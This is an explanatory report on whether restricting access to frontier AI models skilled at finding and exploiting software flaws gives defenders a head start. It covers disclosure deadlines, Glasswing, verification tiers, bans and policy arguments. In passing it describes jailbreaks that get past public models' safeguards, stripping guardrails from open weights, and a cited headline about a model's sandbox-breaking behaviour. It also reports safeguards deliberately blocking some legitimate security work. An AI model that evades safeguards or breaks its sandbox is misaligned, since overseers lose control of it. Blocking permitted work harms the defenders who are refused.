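# Does restricting access to frontier AI models buy defenders time?

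## Software flaws, fixes and the AI models that find them

Restricted access means giving an AI model, or its most dangerous functions, only to users its developer has selected or verified. Some developers now apply it to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, because these have become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the best-known case, the American company Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, but not to the public. Anthropic's reason, given in its announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that such capabilities would soon spread and defenders had to act first. Whether such a head start can work depends a good deal on how software is ordinarily repaired, a slow process that gives attackers many openings.

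### One flaw, from 2017 to 2026

A vulnerability is a software flaw that a stranger can use to make a machine do something its owner does not want. Most bugs are annoying but do not give strangers this power. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability.

CERT/CC is an American centre that has coordinated vulnerability reports for decades. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the handling of a vulnerability into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A flaw called Copy Fail went through all six in the spring of 2026. It was in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of that machine.

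The flaw had been in the code since 2017, so for nine years any attacker who found it first could have used it. Practitioners call a vulnerability with no fix yet a zero-day, because the maintainers (the people responsible for the code) have had zero days to deal with it. The owner of an affected machine can do very little about a zero-day, because they don't know it exists. Criminals and national security agencies collect zero-days and keep them secret, and there is a commercial market in exploits for them. So when a researcher finds an old flaw, nobody can be sure that someone else didn't find it earlier.

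Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori reported this flaw. He used the firm's own AI tool for analysing source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, by the security vendor Tenable, gives the timeline. Lee told the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and the maintainers put a fix into the main version of the kernel on 1 April. The flaw received its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities on 22 April and was publicly announced on 29 April.

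Until 1 April, the danger was that news of the flaw would leak or that someone else would find it. After that date, attackers could also learn about it from the fix, which was public four weeks before the announcement because Linux developers work in the open. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, by Anthropic's researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), describes a fix as a roadmap to the bug, because an attacker can compare the old version with the new one, see what changed and work out why. A vulnerability with a public fix that not everyone has installed is called an N-day, and the time a fix takes to reach the machines that need it is called the patch gap.

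Most Linux users don't run the main version of the kernel but a distribution, a packaged version of Linux whose makers have to pick up the fix and ship it before anyone can install it. Theori published a working exploit with its announcement. CyberScoop reported that the major distributions had issued their patches by then, but Tenable wrote that some of them had not. If Tenable was right, users of those distributions faced a public exploit with no update to install. A notice from UCLA, *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, urged everyone to patch or apply a workaround as soon as possible. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, soon added Copy Fail to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using.

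A flaw's announcement and the release of its fix each have a date, but deployment continues until every machine has the update, and a machine that nobody maintains may never get it.

### Keeping the secret until the fix is ready

Lee told the maintainers before telling the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC defines it as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while people work on a remedy. The finder and the maintainer usually agree not to publish before a set date, and the period until then is called an embargo. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that unless the parties have signed an agreement, an embargo is only a courtesy that the finder extends to the maintainer.

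A maintainer with no deadline can leave a reported flaw unfixed indefinitely, which is why Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, launched in 2014 with a strict 90-day disclosure deadline. Anthropic, which now finds flaws in bulk with its own models, follows the same standard in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026). It aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner, with 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, the target drops to 7 days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* instead leaves timelines open-ended by default, out of consideration for developers.

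Both policies involve the same basic trade-off. A longer embargo gives the maintainer more time to write a good fix, but it also leaves more time for the flaw to leak or for someone else to find it. According to CERT/CC, the chance that an embargo fails grows "dramatically" with the number of people who know about the flaw. An embargo becomes pointless once the flaw leaks or there is evidence that attackers are using it. A second, independent report of the flaw is a reason to hurry, because it suggests that the flaw is easy to find.

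Linux had an example within days of Copy Fail. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported a related pair of kernel flaws, named Dirty Frag, to the maintainers on 29 and 30 April. On 7 May he sent the details to the private mailing list that distributions use to coordinate. That day, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), an unrelated third party published the details and an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then released everything with the maintainers' agreement, while one of the two flaws still had no patch. It was unclear at the time whether the third party had found the flaw independently.

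AI tools make it more likely that a second person will find the same flaw. By May 2026 the Linux kernel's security list was getting so many AI-generated reports, with so many duplicates, that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called it almost unmanageable. According to the project's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Torvalds concluded that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret", and the kernel's rule is now to treat them as public from the start, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer writing to an open-source security mailing list, counted the makers of three widely used DNS servers among those who seem to agree that an embargo is pointless for a flaw others can trivially discover.

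That reasoning holds for flaws that widely available tools can find. A head start would help defenders most with flaws that only a restricted model can find, because those might stay secret for longer.

### Why the same model helps both sides

Maintainers fixing a program and attackers breaking into it both start by reading the code to find where it does something its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's own technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the model was not separately trained for attack. They attribute its skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made it better at patching.

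Building exploits helps defenders as well as attackers. Maintainers have more bug reports than they have time to handle, and a working exploit shows that a bug matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Someone reading the code might have assumed that the system's standard protections made the flaw harmless. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed that the protections did not apply there. A developer who managed to remove a model's ability to build exploits would therefore also deprive defenders of a way to identify serious bugs.

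An attacker with a working exploit needs only one machine that is still vulnerable, while a defender who has found the same flaw still has all the later phases ahead, and these move at human speed. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of its models' findings in open-source software listed 37,966 candidate flaws, 5,087 reported to maintainers and 629 patched. The number patched was bound to be the lowest, because many candidates await review, some will turn out to be false, and patches take time to write. "Patched" here means that the maintainers have produced a fix, not necessarily that users have installed it.

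### Finding, exploiting, attacking

News reports often conflate three abilities: finding a vulnerability, proving it exploitable by writing code that works, and running a whole attack on a real organisation. A model can be much better at one of these than at the others.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's public model of early 2026, was already good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's researchers sent 112 of its bug reports to the makers of the Firefox browser, and every one was genuine. But the model was very poor at exploiting flaws. Given those it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. These are the developer's own figures and cover one component of one program. An attacker who exploits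 the engine also typically needs further exploits to reach the rest of the computer. Still, a gap this wide between the two models is unlikely to be due to luck.

Mythos Preview had limits. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video for a large part of the internet, but the researchers thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. It also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did better where the attacker already had an account on the machine, combining two, three or sometimes four flaws, each of little use alone, into a route to complete control. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), the model's developers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues say they were most concerned by its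 ability to turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and join those parts into a complete chain.

An attacker with a complete chain of exploits still has to choose a target, get the exploits to it and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues note that all of this takes time and resources. The attacker then has to achieve the goal of the break-in, such as stealing data or demanding a ransom. Exploit-building matters in this debate because, by their account, it has historically been the step most held up by a shortage of experts. If a model removed that shortage, attackers would still have to carry out the other steps. The model also wouldn't help the many attackers who don't need an exploit because they can get in with a stolen password.

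So a claim that another model has "caught up" with Mythos Preview means little unless we know which ability it refers to. A model could match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, which is useful to a maintainer, but remain far behind at exploiting them.

### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of its weights, the very large set of numbers, produced by training, that determines what the model does. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, and the weights stay on computers the developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source AI in the strict sense, which also requires the training data and code. Most open-weight models do not meet that standard, but the difference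 hardly matters for security because the weights are enough to run the model.

The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, watch for suspicious use, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. None of this works on a copy that someone else is running. De Gregorio finds that a user with the weights bypasses the usual safeguards (access controls, rate limits and monitoring). The refusals that developers train into a model are soon removed too, because retraining a model slightly costs far less than training it did. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of versions of advanced models with every guardrail deliberately removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Misuse is also harder to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which cites the International AI Safety Report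 of February 2026.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, because copies will keep working on other people's machines even if the developer deletes the original files. A developer who starts with fifty users can always admit more. But others may still get the same abilities despite the restriction. A thief might copy the weights or, more probably, another developer will train a model that does the same things, and may publish it.

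Restriction can therefore only delay attackers. The value of that delay depends on whether it leaves fewer usable flaws when attackers catch up than open release, meaning release to everyone at once, would have. A flaw is usable if attackers can exploit it and it is still present on machines they care about, so a flaw with a published fix that nobody has installed still counts. Open release would have given the model to attackers on the first day, but also to every defender, including the great majority whom no developer would have thought to select for access.

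## How developers and governments have restricted access

Anthropic's list of about fifty organisations is one way to restrict a model. A developer can also keep the model to itself, release it in stages, give access to applicants who prove who they are and what they do, or offer two versions of the model, one of which refuses dangerous work. A developer that normally publishes its weights can delay publishing them. A government can also order a developer to cut users off.

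This comparison includes government bans and models that nobody outside the company can use, because both keep a capability from attackers and defenders alike. Neither strictly fits the definition of restricted access, since a ban takes the choice of users away from the developer and an internal model has no selected users. Some of these measures are meant to buy time and then end, while others are meant to last as long as the model is on sale.

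### GPT-2: withheld, then released in stages

In an early case, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was concerned about malicious applications of the technology. The research that followed dealt mostly with disinformation and extremist propaganda, not software flaws.

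OpenAI then turned to staged release, which means widening access to a model in steps, with time between them to learn and prepare. It released increasingly large versions of the model, starting with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models* (Solaiman, 2019), the gaps were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

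Four research organisations studied the full GPT-2 model before its public release. One, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideology. Another, Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. They gave the full model 6.91 out of 10 and the previous version 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model.

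Restricting GPT-2 did not stop others from replicating it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, though none had yet published a full-size model. Some of the teams able to publish one had chosen staged release themselves, so the delay during those months depended partly on their restraint. By November, other developers had published larger models, but OpenAI finished its staged release anyway to give the field a complete test case.

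When OpenAI released the most capable version of GPT-2, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That is hard to interpret, because only the smaller versions had been publicly available until then, and they may not have been much use to anyone malicious. GPT-2 is also a poor guide to whether restricting access helps people who defend software. OpenAI's partners used the time to study the model, and nobody had a backlog of known flaws to repair before the next release.

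### Glasswing: the developer picks the organisations

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it said that Mythos Preview, the model it was restricting, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

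Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations. They were to use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code. The purpose, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, was to give defenders "a head start". Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

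*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) points out that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is also good publicity. Willison, an independent software developer without access to the model, still found the risk credible and thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. Some evidence for the danger came from outside Anthropic. Willison noted that maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said they were already receiving a flood of good AI-generated bug reports.

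The announcement set no end date for the restrictions. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but it wanted to eventually release equally capable models. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test the safeguards on a less capable model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The recipients included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

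Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also estimates how long the head start might last. The company expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that some might release them without safeguards. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about two hundred members, and selecting organisations one at a time would not close that gap.

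### Verification: users apply and prove who they are

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security workers ask for access and OpenAI checks them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, individuals could verify their identity on a website, companies could ask a representative for team-wide access, and researchers who needed the most permissive models could apply for an invitation-only tier.

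On 14 April, a week after Glasswing, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI argued for this partly on principle. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it rejected the idea that it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and said it wanted objective criteria that it could increasingly automate.

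OpenAI's approach differed less from Anthropic's than it might seem, because OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Its ordinary verified users got existing models with fewer refusals. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers who wanted it to keep no record of their requests, since misuse would be harder to notice.

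Trusted Access for Cyber became the system of rules for Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak access into two tiers, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Anthropic made a similar change on 6 October, when it relaunched its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers that included Mythos models. The programme had previously offered a single level of access, which did not include any Mythos model. The table gives the terms in autumn 2026, as set out by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

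| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults applying for themselves, businesses, governments | Sorting bug reports, reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches | Fewer refusals on some models only |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations only | Authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Newest cyber model needs separate approval |
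| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check; decision usually due in two days |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations only | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Up to 75 users, background checks, evidence of past work |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations only | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

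Both companies require users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. No identity check can guarantee that users comply. Verification mostly serves to attach a name to the account, so that a user who misuses the model has something to lose. Anthropic also generally requires enrolled users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

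Within these tiers, developers still release the newest and most permissive models in stages. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Only some Daybreak Red customers got it at first. The company planned to admit the other approved Red customers over the following weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. So one product can combine selection, verification and staged release.

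### One model in two versions

The restrictions on Mythos Preview also excluded outsiders who only wanted help with physics or ordinary programming. To avoid this, Anthropic released its next model under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was open to all users, while Claude Mythos 5 was available only to Glasswing partners, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published with an update on 9 November, confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

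Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen for high-risk work. In version 5.2 they block exploit-building, simulated attacks and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. Both are older, less capable Anthropic models. An attacker who asks Fable for an exploit should therefore do no better than with a model that was already public.

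Some defenders lose access in the same way. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate security work might get routed away from Fable (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). The company has since loosened the screening. Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). It also says the safeguards are as robust as before, but outsiders will find that difficult to check.

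Anthropic's large business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme. They run it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them.

OpenAI similarly split access to its model Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold in its safety rules. That threshold applies to models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build exploits for them without human guidance. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. General users would soon get Astra with those safeguards on. Its advanced cybersecurity functions would go first to a small group of testers and then, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), to Daybreak Blue users.

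A spokesperson said at a briefing covered by Fortune (2026) that OpenAI wanted to help companies prevent attacks without helping attackers. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, because it sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The safety reason can still be true, but a developer is also choosing early customers when it chooses testers.

The second step was narrower than the September announcement suggested. In late November, users with only Blue approval still had Astra's standard safeguards. To get fewer refusals, a Blue user had to belong to an organisation that also had Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval for the request itself. Independent researchers can apply for Blue but not Red, so almost three months after the announcement they were normally still waiting for fewer refusals.

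These restrictions rely on the safeguards in the public version, which people get around with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, though other layers of protection may catch some of those. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and says it aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce.

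If someone finds a broad jailbreak for Fable or Astra, the public version may work much like the restricted version. If the developer notices, it can repair the safeguard or withdraw the model, neither of which would be possible if it had published the weights.

### GLM-5.3: the weights come two weeks late

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which in the company's own tests came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but lagged at exploiting them. Z.ai normally publishes its models' weights, but it said it would wait about two weeks to release these because the model was so capable at security work. In the meantime only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported.

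Z.ai said it needed the time to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. According to CNA, it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. These measures could work on Z.ai's own service much as they do at OpenAI, but Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

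Two weeks is a very short head start for defenders. Under the standard 90-day disclosure deadline, a maintainer who learned of a flaw on the first day of the delay could still have had eleven weeks left to fix it when the weights came out. The partners could have repaired some of their own most urgent flaws. Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams instead of remaining under the control of a few closed-model providers. On that view, publishing the weights is what helps defenders, and the delay is a last safety check more than a head start.

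### The US government's ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government imposed the strictest measure of the year on 12 June 2026, within days of the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was an export-control directive, a legal instrument for preventing foreign access to sensitive technology.

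Anthropic switched the two models off for everyone, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Few online services are set up to determine their users' nationality at a few hours' notice. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to do so.

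The government's aim is less clear. By Anthropic's account, the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, but denied that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

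This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a strong incentive to play the jailbreak down. Even so, the order was badly suited to protecting software. If the worry was Fable's safeguards, there was no obvious need to take Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had chosen because attacks on their software would do the most damage. The partners kept some access because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models, apparently including Mythos Preview.

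The government later revoked the controls, as Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University note in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026). They argue that such measures can only be temporary because other companies soon catch up. The ban had ended by late August, when Anthropic was again widening defenders' access to Mythos 5, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

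### Which restrictions were supposed to end

A restriction meant to buy time needs something that will end it. GLM-5.3's restriction had an end date about two weeks away, and GPT-2's ended through a series of releases over nine months. Glasswing had no end date, but Anthropic named the safeguards that would allow a wider release and roughly forecast when rivals would make the restriction pointless. OpenAI's first group of Astra testers was a step toward wider access, but OpenAI gave no date for the next step. The export-control directive is hard to classify because Anthropic's account mentions neither an end date nor a condition for lifting it.

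Restrictions also differ in who gets the extra time. Z.ai wanted time for its own assessments and safeguards, as did OpenAI when it delayed Astra. Such a delay may make the eventual release safer, but it doesn't by itself fix anyone's software. Glasswing is the clearest attempt to give other organisations time to fix flaws in their software before attackers could find them, so it is the main test of whether a head start works.

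The verification programmes and the two-version models, by contrast, have no stated end date. Anthropic plans for its programme to cover new models as they appear. The aim is that unknown users who want the dangerous functions will always have to give a name and a reason, or use a weaker model. Such a rule can be useful even if defenders never finish patching, but it loses most of its value for a given model once attackers can download an equally capable one.

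Anthropic set up Glasswing in April as an urgent measure for about fifty organisations, and in October began moving its members into Specialized Access, the top tier of a programme with no planned end. By then, the public had access to a model from the same family with the cyber functions blocked. A freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid account could apply for some of those functions and expect an answer in about two days.

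## The argument for a head start, premise by premise

Policy researchers developed most of the argument for a head start before any AI model could hack well enough to make it urgent. They began with the cost of training, because it largely determines who gets a new capability first and how soon others follow.

### Why the biggest spenders get there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the fact that training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to label a standard collection of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the fall came from hardware, since a dollar bought about twice as much computation every two years. Researchers also found better methods, which in image recognition halved the computation needed about every nine months. Together,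 these cut the cost by roughly 70% a year.

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute and f describes how efficiently that money turns into performance. As f improves, developers need less money to reach a given p, so more of them can afford it (the access effect). A developer who keeps spending the same i also gets a higher p (the performance effect). Developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and by the time smaller ones catch up, the leaders usually have something better.

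Pilz and colleagues define the "critical period" as the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people. They suggest that leading developers use this period to find software flaws with their best models before weaker models can exploit them. Anthropic set up Glasswing to do roughly this nearly two and a half years later.

The paper's basic model assumes that people can use only AI models they train themselves, so a criminal would have to wait until training a dangerous one became cheap enough for an individual. The paper acknowledges that criminals can also download a published model or steal an unpublished one. The critical period can therefore end as soon as one developer that can afford to train a dangerous model publishes it. When that happens depends on the price of computation and on how readily companies like Z.ai publish their models.

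A leader's advantage can also shrink if a task has a ceiling, a point beyond which a better model makes no practical difference. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model can improve on them only slightly. If finding flaws had a similar ceiling, defenders with the newest model would eventually find few flaws that attackers with an older one would miss. The leaders might still keep an advantage by running many more copies at once.

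The argument also assumes that a better model can undo the harm a weaker one makes possible. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this holds in biology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. In software, by contrast, maintainers can usually fix a flaw once they know about it.

### Using the time to adapt

A head start is of little use if nothing changes before it ends. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that control an AI capability, such as restricting access, from measures that reduce the harm it does once people have it. The paper calls the second kind adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions but also prepare for a warmer climate.

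They argue that control gets harder as more developers become able to train a given model, and that it also blocks useful work. Adaptation can still help after control fails. In their example of a terrorist group attacking critical infrastructure, governments can make such attacks harder to attempt, for instance by detecting intrusions early. Defenders can make the attack fail by patching the flaws it exploits. If it succeeds, a hospital with backup power can keep treating patients.

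Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time for this work. Patching is only one part of the work and protects only against known flaws, while backup power helps regardless of which flaw the attackers used.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the available time the adaptation buffer. She was responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep catastrophically misusable models away from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner shares their worry about misuse and is open to each of these measures, but she thinks a serious attempt to stop the spread of such models indefinitely would fail and would threaten freedom.

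Toner's reason is again the falling cost. A government can keep track of the most advanced models by watching the few companies that can afford to train them. But if it wants to stop people from getting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

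Nuclear weapons are easier to control than model weights, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, while weights can be copied at almost no cost. Still, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, enforcing nuclear controls has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. A permanent ban on the spread of model weights would probably need far more intrusive enforcement.

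Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open release, which Toner supports as a temporary measure, and researchers can lengthen it by testing models well enough to see a dangerous capability coming sooner. Restricting access can only delay the end of the buffer. For hacking, the buffer arguably began before April 2026, since people could already see from earlier models where AI hacking capabilities were heading.

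Toner also suggests using the time more broadly, to teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, build defensive products on the best available models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. A water company can train its staff or rehearse a shutdown without access to Mythos Preview.

She doesn't promise that any of this will be enough. The buffer may be too short, or operators may find it too hard to change how they work. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. That would end the buffer without a new model being released, and no developer's access rules could prevent it.

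### Differential access

A head start depends on the difference between what defenders and attackers can do. In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report on how to widen that difference. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall in *Beyond Glasswing* that they and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" for this strategy of shaping access to AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

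The strategy has three variants. A developer can promote access to a fairly harmless model by offering it widely and helping defenders adopt it. It can manage access to a riskier model by giving verified defenders more access than the public gets. It can deny access to the most dangerous models by default, with exceptions for a select few. The choice depends on the model's capability, the defender's competence, and how much damage would follow if attackers broke into the defender's systems. Even the strictest variant is supposed to help some defenders, because locking everyone out would leave defenders unprepared if an attacker got a similar model elsewhere.

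The 2025 report also proposed that AI developers form small coalitions with organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation to speed up software testing and patching. All three became Glasswing partners. Ee and Kraprayoon were not satisfied with Glasswing or OpenAI's programme, because neither had a concrete plan for using model access to improve defence where it was most needed. They compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which buys time but has to be followed by vaccination.

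Ee and Kraprayoon's equivalent of vaccination has three parts: deciding which defenders need help first, turning models into tools those defenders can use, and delivering the tools along with people who can install them. Access alone isn't enough for a hospital, for example, because someone has to supervise a new tool and fit it into systems that can't stop while the staff experiment. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for much of this work because security vendors have little incentive to build products for small, poorly funded organisations.

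Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* proposes that the US government negotiate access for its agencies, its contractors and the operators of critical infrastructure. Glasswing deals mostly with commercial and open-source software and leaves out software built for the government, an omission only the government can correct.

They support restricted access but acknowledge its problems. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so an organisation with a lot of software to check may get more protection from a cheaper model. Restriction also makes the model a target for thieves. Its security depends on the developer, any contractors and every partner organisation, so each new partner can repair more software but also gives thieves another place to try.

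### Five premises

Together, these works suggest an argument with five premises, all of which must be true. The premises may hold for one kind of software and not for another.

| Premise | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| The model would give attackers something they lack. | Many attackers already succeed with weaker models, stolen passwords and old flaws that nobody has patched. |
| Restriction keeps it from them for a useful time. | Another developer can release a comparable model at any moment, whatever the first developer does. |
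| Defenders close flaws in that time. | The model mostly speeds up finding flaws, while writing, testing and installing fixes remains slow. |
| Attackers would have used the flaws that defenders close. | Attackers use only a small fraction of all flaws, so most repairs may prevent no attack. |
| The gain exceeds the cost. | Most defenders lose access too, along with everyone who wanted the model for something harmless. |

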